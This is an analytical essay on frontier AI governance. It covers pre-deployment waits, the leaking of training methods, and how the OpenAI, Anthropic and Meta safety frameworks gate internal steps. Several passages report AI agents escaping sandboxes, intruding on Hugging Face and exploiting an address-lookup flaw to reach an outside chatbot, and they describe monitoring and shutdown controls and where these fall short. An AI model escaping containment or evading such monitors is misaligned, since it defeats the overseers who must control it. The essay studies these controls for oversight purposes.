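On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes speed limits on AI's self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. He suggests that the law start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another.

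A two-week wait is long enough to learn something useful. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared only after its one-day review, when staff used it for real work. If staff can use a new model for other work during the wait, under close monitoring, they should see any bad behaviour that is fairly common. Outside evaluators could examine the model too. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), evaluators from METR and two other organisations now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models.

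Staff could also use the time to test what the new model passes on. They could train a copy of the successor's planned base model on a sample of the new model's output and examine the result. A small sample might be enough. In on-policy experiments by Tang and colleagues, a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did, although the models were very small. Testing only the new model is a poor substitute, because how biased a model is may not show how much bias it passes on. In the same study, moving the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning left the teacher about equally biased, but it passed on much less of the bias.

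Some flaws would almost certainly last longer than the wait. The chain-of-thought error affected three models before Anthropic disclosed it. OpenAI and Anthropic took far longer than two weeks to discover or stop some of their agents' unauthorised activity. Bad research advice may take even longer to detect, because staff have to build on it before they can see that it was wrong.

Still, the wait can be worthwhile even if it catches few flaws. In the hypothetical example, catching the flaw before the second run would save 100 days of retraining, so delaying that run by the full 14 days would save time on average if the wait had more than a 14% chance of catching such a flaw. The real delay would probably be shorter, since research can continue with older models. A company that would have kept a flawed successor rather than retrain it saves no time by catching the flaw, but it avoids building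 that successor.

The wait may do more to slow AI development than to reveal flaws. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small model improvement.

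The start date of the 14-day wait matters because Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. A wait that began only with the finished model would leave out the checkpoints already in use. The rule should cover any checkpoint capable enough to help with research, even if it hasn't reached any of the automated-research thresholds in the company's safety framework. The rule also needs a named person who reviews the evidence on the last day and can extend the wait, because otherwise the model would start work on its successor on day 15 regardless of the test results.

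## Publishing or leaking research methods

A company that trains a model also learns how to train the next one, and that knowledge can leak even if no files do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), divides such algorithmic insights into techniques for pretraining, for improving a model afterwards, and for running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

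### Why knowledge is harder to contain than weights

The weights are one large file, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Know-how is spread across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and many staff need it for their daily work. Some of it is bulky, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but the most valuable ideas are often short. RAND's experts thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

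Over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, sending the hypothetical 1-terabyte model would take 93 days. Sending a one-page description of a training method, which is about 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, would take a fortieth of a second. Someone could also reveal the method in conversation. A court can order a competitor to stop using a stolen method, but the competitor's researchers would still know it.

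A stolen method is less dangerous than stolen weights in one respect, because a thief can run the weights immediately but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make much use of a method. However, a method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen RLHF before it was published could have made each of their own models much more useful.

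### Five routes out of a company

A paper usually reveals the most, because it is written so that outsiders can understand and repeat the work. The company can withdraw the paper, but readers will still know what they learned from it.

Released code saves those readers some effort because it has to contain settings that a paper can leave out, and because they can run it without fully understanding it.

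A product can disclose a method even if the company publishes nothing about it. Once customers see that a model does better when it reasons at length before answering, competitors know the approach is worth funding. Other techniques leave no visible trace in the product.

Departing employees take their knowledge with them. The data company Zeki analysed researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months and found that 25% had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Even employees who honour every confidentiality agreement remember which experiments failed, and so avoid repeating them.

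The last way a method can leak is through theft. A company that doesn't notice the theft has no reason to change its plans, and if a rival catches up, the company can't tell whether the rival stole the method or developed it independently.

### RAND's five levels of protection

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. The insight levels are cumulative, and for each one RAND assumes that the company also has the matching protections for weights.

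| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
| ISL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; secure channels; exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; monitoring of information that moves between them; no personal devices for research |
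| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access; review of staff publications |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physically isolated sites; vetted staff who work in only one top compartment; no remote work |

A compartment is a body of knowledge that only listed people may see. RAND gives the example of a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the head of the team working on the recipe gives the researcher a summary instead. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and at ISL4 two people must approve it and the copy carries a hidden mark. At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know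 who works on the recipe.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how feasible each of 44 kinds of attack was and how well protections worked against it. Several were feasible even for amateurs, mainly because of defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords. The experts worried most about people, including staff who accidentally give something away at a conference. An internal AI assistant with broad access to the company's code is a newer problem, since it may reveal one team's secrets to another.

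The experts agreed on the basic measures but disagreed about the expensive ones. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the panel may have underestimated how much the upper levels would slow that research, which often combines ideas from several teams. Compartments could also hinder safety work. Anthropic's chain-of-thought error, for example, was in its training code, and a safety reviewer without access to that code would have been unlikely to find it.

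No level of protection makes a leak reversible. A hidden mark on a document can help a company find out who leaked it, but only after someone else has read it.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of a method spreading began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved steadily with more training and more time to think. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, the full o1 solved 74% of problems, against 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few examples of the model's reasoning but not the training algorithm, the data or the scoring rules, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

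On 20 November, 69 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) announced a preview of its own reasoning model and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. In January 2025 the company released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper. The licence let anyone train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

The core of the published method is short. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a simple program checks which are correct. Each answer then gets a score relative to the group:

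A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the answer's reward. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

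DeepSeek did not publish its training data or many of its settings, so other groups had to work those out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., May 2025) surveyed the results. One project, Light-R1, scored 73.0% on AIME with a mid-sized model, compared with 72.6% for a same-sized model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Another, LIMO, reached 57.1% with 817 training examples.

These results overstate what developers can do with a paper alone, because most of the training examples came from R1 itself, which anyone could download. Projects that repeated the reinforcement learning are a better test of the method. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes two, SimpleRL-Reason in Hong Kong and TinyZero at Berkeley, which tried to reproduce R1-Zero's behaviour in small models or on a low budget. They spread the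 technique quickly, but neither came close to producing a frontier model. DeepSeek itself had spent far more than the $5.6 million it reported for the final training run of R1's base model. RAND cites analysts who put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### Copying and independent discovery

It is unclear how much DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's work. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web text, including whatever AI-generated text was there. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face. He could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not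 copied OpenAI, but he thought other groups' replications showed that R1's results could be explained without copying.

If DeepSeek's account is right, keeping the details secret gave OpenAI a lead of a few months at most. DeepSeek could work out the details itself once it knew that the approach worked, and it may have been pursuing the approach even before then.

A simple model shows why secrecy is weak when many groups want the same method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five rivals are looking for a method and each would need 30 months on average to find it alone. If their searches are independent and equally likely to succeed in any month, the average wait is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 months for the first success and about 68 months for the last. If the first to succeed publishes, all five have the method after an average of 6 months instead of 68.

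One company therefore achieves little by keeping a method secret unless the others do too. In practice, rivals read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so their searches aren't independent and could succeed or fail together. The model also leaves out the effect of seeing a working product, which would shorten every search.

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough measure of how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its estimate from an earlier period was three months.

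*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual lag at 6 to 18 months.

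AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

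None of these figures measures only how fast methods spread. A follower also needs time to buy chips and train a model, and may learn from a closed model's outputs as well as from papers. The count usually starts at the closed model's release, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. Still, given these figures, a typical training technique is unlikely to give a company an exclusive advantage for years.

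### The case for publishing

Outsiders can check research methods only if they can see them. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek added details about R1's training data and safety in response to the referees. Tunstall said that without such openness "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". In *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve its algorithms.

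Publication also spreads safety methods to companies that would not have developed them. Developers know about subliminal learning, for example, because researchers published their experiments. If each company had to discover such a fault alone, some would find it only after building a flawed successor.

A third benefit is that published methods let universities and smaller companies take part in research that a few firms would otherwise control. This offers some protection against the concentration of power that worried Stix and colleagues, but only a limited amount, because publishing a method doesn't provide the chips needed to use it at full scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society gains from the wide spread of general techniques, and they take no side.

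Part of this debate is about releasing weights, not publishing methods. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. That is a good argument for having a capable model available, but a paper on how to train one would not have helped Hugging Face in time.

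### Results that serve both safety and capability

A company can't easily publish its safety research and keep its capabilities research secret, because the same result often belongs to both. The long reasoning that made o1 better at mathematics also made it safer by OpenAI's measures. OpenAI taught o1-preview to reason about the company's safety rules, and the model answered 93.4% of difficult harmful requests safely, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The company also hoped to use the chain of thought to monitor the model. A full explanation of the safety gain would have revealed a good deal about how to build a reasoning model.

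RLHF has the same double use, since it makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. A less obvious example is the warning in DeepSeek's paper that using another model as the judge can lead to reward hacking. This is useful evidence for safety researchers, but it can also help a competitor avoid wasting a training run.

A research project's label is a poor guide to what its results make possible. A reviewer therefore has to ask what each result in a paper would let a reader do, and compare the help it gives safety teams with the time it saves everyone else.

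### How companies decide

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

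The reported aim was to stop competitors from benefiting, which can conflict with the purpose of a safety gate. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers described the company holding back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Users and safety researchers would have wanted to see both.

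Strict publication rules may also spread knowledge by prompting researchers to leave. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the company less attractive to people who care about research. Staff also told Nolan about low morale, rivals' pay offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the rules are at most part of the explanation. But if even a few researchers left for competitors because they couldn't publish, they could have taken with them the knowledge that the embargo was meant to protect.

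OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought from users. It wanted to monitor the reasoning, which meant keeping it free of training pressure, and it did not want to show users unfiltered reasoning. It also cited competitive advantage. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons would have been enough on its own.

Governments can restrict a method only before it becomes public, because an export licence can't stop people abroad from downloading what is already available. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

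### Delay, omitted details and selective sharing

A company can delay publishing its methods as a compromise between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. If performance per unit of computing still doubles every eight months, a rival whose methods are six months old needs about 1.7 times as much computing for the same result. A six-month embargo could create a gap that large only if it covered every new technique and rivals invented nothing themselves. In the example with five rivals, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the method before a six-month embargo ends. Delay is more useful when it gives someone time for a specific task, such as repairing software that the method would help attackers break into.

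Leaving out details preserves more of the scientific record, but the case of R1 suggests that it delays competent readers by only a few months. Omitting details should work better for a large training system than for an idea that fits in a paragraph. AI models may soon fill in many of the gaps. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Rebuilding a training method from a paper is a different task, but it also involves recovering what the publisher left out. Another drawback of omitting details is that referees can't check what a company has removed.

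Sharing research only with selected parties, such as a government institute or another company's safety team, keeps much of the benefit of outside review. A developer could tell them about a new form of reward hacking and how to test for it without revealing how it trained the model that showed it. Anyone who receives the full method might pass it on, so this works best when the developer shares with few recipients and tells them only what they need. Universities and small companies benefit little because they are rarely included.

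### Which disclosures matter for longest

Publishing a paper or code becomes practically irreversible immediately, because the company can't find everyone who has read or copied it. The same is true of announcing a product that proves an approach works. A departing employee's knowledge reaches a rival only when the employee explains or uses it there, so until then a contract may still prevent the loss. A company has a fair chance of containing a leak only if it stays internal, as when someone posts a training recipe in the wrong company channel and deletes it after a few trusted colleagues have seen it.

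Most of these losses stop mattering long before anyone could reverse them. If a general technique that makes training cheaper gets out, others will keep using it, but the disclosure probably brings its spread forward only by months, because many well-funded groups are looking for the same thing.

Disclosure brings a method forward by much more when few people are looking for it. If only one group in the earlier example were searching, disclosure would bring the method forward by 30 months instead of six, and if nobody were, it might do so by decades. Few people may be looking for a cheap way to make ordinary models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon, because most companies have no commercial reason to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are particularly concerned about techniques applied after pretraining, since a small team could use them on models that are already public.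 Such a method would work on every suitable open-weight model already downloaded, and no later safeguard could reach those copies. A company that finds such a method should immediately restrict it to the few staff who need it.

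## What company safety frameworks require before each step

When staff find a dangerous method or train a dangerous model, the company largely decides for itself whether to stop. In a safety framework, the company commits publicly to how it will decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's 2023 proposal and counts twelve companies that have adopted it.

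A company that writes that it "will" do something has made a commitment, while wording such as "may", "aim to" or "as appropriate" leaves it free to do something else.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five conditions, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy it. OpenAI doesn't consider whether its own steps, such as giving staff a new model, are irreversible.

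A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High: the model can | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help a novice make a known weapon | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help |
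| Cybersecurity | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automate AI research |

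Cybersecurity is the only one of the three areas with a rule at the High level about how staff use the model. The framework requires safeguards against misuse before customers get a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but not before staff do. If a model is High only in self-improvement, the company could start using it to develop its successor as soon as the security controls were in place.

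OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is easier than building them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI commits to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which would require them to work. A company in a hurry could choose the looser reading and resume development once it had specified the safeguards but before it had built them.

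Either of two signs would meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. One is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. The second sign would come late, because three months at that pace would produce about three new generations, each of which might have helped build the next. The first could trigger the rule sooner.

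### Who decides at OpenAI, and on what evidence

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It will also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. The rules cover agents that only staff use if they are a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

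The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel from across the company. It reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, which is a real check on a product that OpenAI hosts, but a reversal would come too late if the model had already reached systems outside the company.

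OpenAI's security controls for High models include approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and procedures for rolling changes back. Both would help OpenAI undo a model's work. But unlike RAND's security levels, the controls are not tied to a class of attacker, so it is hard to tell whom they should keep out. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and put more effort into red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can find a hole in a sandbox, but it gives staff little practice in stopping a run.

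OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It could do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the change meaningfully increased the risk.

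### Astra and the planned rewrite

The Critical rule had its first real use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical. It announced on 18 August that the framework would change, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, and the company still relies on the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

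OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, but smaller runs continued. Some Astra work went ahead because it met new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until they met them. This partial pause fits the looser reading of the rule, under which work can resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

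It also meant OpenAI was still working out the safeguards when it needed them. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that companies should publish their criteria before they decide that a model has reached a level. It also warns that improvised safeguards may hold for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model. The objection is strong because outsiders can't check whether a company has met a standard that it wrote while deciding about a particular model.

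Another weakness of rules based on capability is that staff must first estimate the capability correctly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI "aims" to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system pages staff, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring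 uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, which gives some idea of the computing needed to keep a step reversible.

### Safety cases before reinforcement learning continues

OpenAI's most ambitious proposed requirement applies to training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft.

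卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes the case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run.
2. A second person writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
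3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline, the run pauses automatically.
5. If staff discover something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, they activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

This process has all four parts of a decision gate, and it applies before a model is finished. It also gives reviewers the power to refuse, which the 2025 framework does not.

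Letting any one reviewer veto a run makes a flawed run considerably more likely to be stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If one objection is enough, the chance of stopping the run is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If at least two had to object, it would be 50%. An individual veto also delays more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, about 27% will face a veto. The 87.5% is optimistic, because people who read the same document tend to miss the same things. The dissenting report should help, since it gives reviewers an account that the training team did not write.

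The guidelines would also make it easier to undo a model's influence on its successors. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including the data it generated and the work it graded, and remove the effects if necessary. A company needs records of those uses to decide how far back to retrain. Senior leaders would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident, which might make them less willing to approve a run without careful scrutiny.

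Most of this is still a plan. 卜 writes that teams "must" take these steps, but OpenAI calls them initial guidelines and was working on a framework to codify them. Both news accounts report that OpenAI had begun applying them and expected them to change. In the final version, OpenAI will have to decide whether the chief executive, who makes the final decision under the 2025 framework, can overrule a veto.

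### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

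During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds through a central system called Control Room, even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too.

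OpenAI gives three reasons for keeping the strictest controls at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training, people do not watch each action, and research can involve much larger groups of agents than a product does. In one case, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the motion of fluids.

These controls were partly a response to another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

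When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before allowing it, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying past work from Codex. They also install the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that customers get. For biology, this goes further than the 2025 framework. By default, OpenAI also requires staff who use Codex to use Auto-Review, a tool that checks potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user.

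It is less clear who decides whether a model moves to the next stage. A board committee oversees the process, and the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage but is not required to. This is a weak safeguard when a model first gets access to the company's own systems.

### Anthropic's change to Risk Reports

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on capability thresholds, which a model either had or hadn't reached. Version 3, from February 2026, puts more weight on Risk Reports, in which the company regularly assesses the overall danger from its models.

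Anthropic quoted one of the new rules in its April account of Mythos Preview. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, it "must" publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. This rule relies on Anthropic's own assessment and does not require the company to stop, whatever that assessment finds. Anthropic "generally" follows the same internal procedures for these updates as for full reports.

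For Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic chose not to offer the model to the general public, though it said its policy had not required this. It also held the 24-hour review before internal use, so it was stricter in this case than one would expect from its release rule.

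There is a good argument for looking at overall risk, because a threshold measures what a model can do, while the danger also depends on how the model tends to behave and how well the company controls it. It is hard to use a threshold to describe a model like Mythos Preview, which was riskier than its predecessors even though it was better aligned.

But an overall judgement is easier to interpret loosely than a binary threshold. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and outsiders can't tell from those labels how much further the rating would have to rise before the company halted any of its work. With a binary threshold, they at least know what the company has promised to do, although staff can still argue about whether a model has reached it.

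The reports cover more than products. The August report also covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. This is better than reviewing only models intended for customers, but a regular report may describe internal use that began weeks earlier.

Version 3 of Anthropic's framework retains some thresholds, including one for automated research, which a model reaches if it compresses two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, because the unusually large improvement in the model's abilities had other causes, but the company was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If METR measured the same thing, this suggests that the company is now close to the threshold. The lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical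 level of self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up. The baselines may differ, but a company whose progress had tripled in speed would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

### Meta's rules on internal use

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. If a model would "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios, Meta would develop or deploy it "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This is stricter than OpenAI's requirement that safeguards be "specified", because Meta's safeguards have to exist and work.

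Meta also predicts a model's abilities before building it and chooses a reference class, a group of comparable models. During training, it compares the new model with those expectations to notice surprises and decide when to run further tests. For example, it would typically test the hacking ability of a model that learns to code well. The timing of these tests doesn't depend on a release date, although a reference class is not much help with a model unlike any before it.

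Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level based on tests without safeguards. That level determines the security measures that Meta "must" implement before it can consider deployment. This requirement takes effect only after the weights exist. Either executive can later ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment. The framework doesn't list refusal as an option, though withholding approval would have the same effect.

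Meta lists internal deployment among the five kinds of deployment it considers when planning a model, so the approval rule arguably covers it. The more specific provisions are weaker because they assess internal use already under way rather than requiring approval before it begins. Meta will "regularly assess" catastrophic risk from internal use and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate", based on monitoring and on tests designed for internal dangers. It will send faster updates if capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate. The public reports accompany closed or open releases, so a model that stayed inside Meta would not necessarily get one.

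### The five internal steps compared

In the table, "gate" means that the company has committed not to proceed until it meets stated conditions, and "review" means that it gathers evidence without a stated power to stop the step. "Not established" means that the evidence does not show whether a rule exists. The table does not assess Google DeepMind or xAI, which also have frameworks.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
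|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using training and tests | Gate at Critical; monitoring also compulsory from Sol level upwards; safety cases still in preparation | Review, in Risk Reports that considered the summer's test incidents afterwards | Review during development; gate if the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe |
| Weight security | Controls required at High; gate at Critical | Review against published targets, some of which Anthropic has postponed | Gate before deployment, but after the weights exist |
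| Internal access | Gate for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity; safety review before leaving the research stage | Review in Risk Reports; a gate in practice for Mythos Preview | Gate if "deployment" includes internal use; otherwise review |
| Work on successors | Gate only at Critical in self-improvement | Review against a research threshold; a 14-day wait as an experiment | Not established |
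| Publishing research methods | No provision found | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI sets the most conditions to meet before a step, but many apply only at the Critical level. Below that level, its strongest protections come from rules it introduced after July 2026 and described in announcements. It can change those rules more easily than a framework that its advisory group has to review.

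The frameworks control a model's work on its successors much less strictly than internal access to the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model could do the work of an engineer for every researcher in the company without triggering any review of what it passes on to the next model. The September guidelines would partly fill this gap by having developers track the data and grades that a bad model had produced.

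The frameworks require the least before publication. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights can require new evidence about risk, but there is no equivalent requirement for publishing a paper that explains how to train the model. A company may well have internal rules on papers, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, but those rules don't necessarily require anyone to assess whether a method is dangerous.

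### What grading the frameworks found

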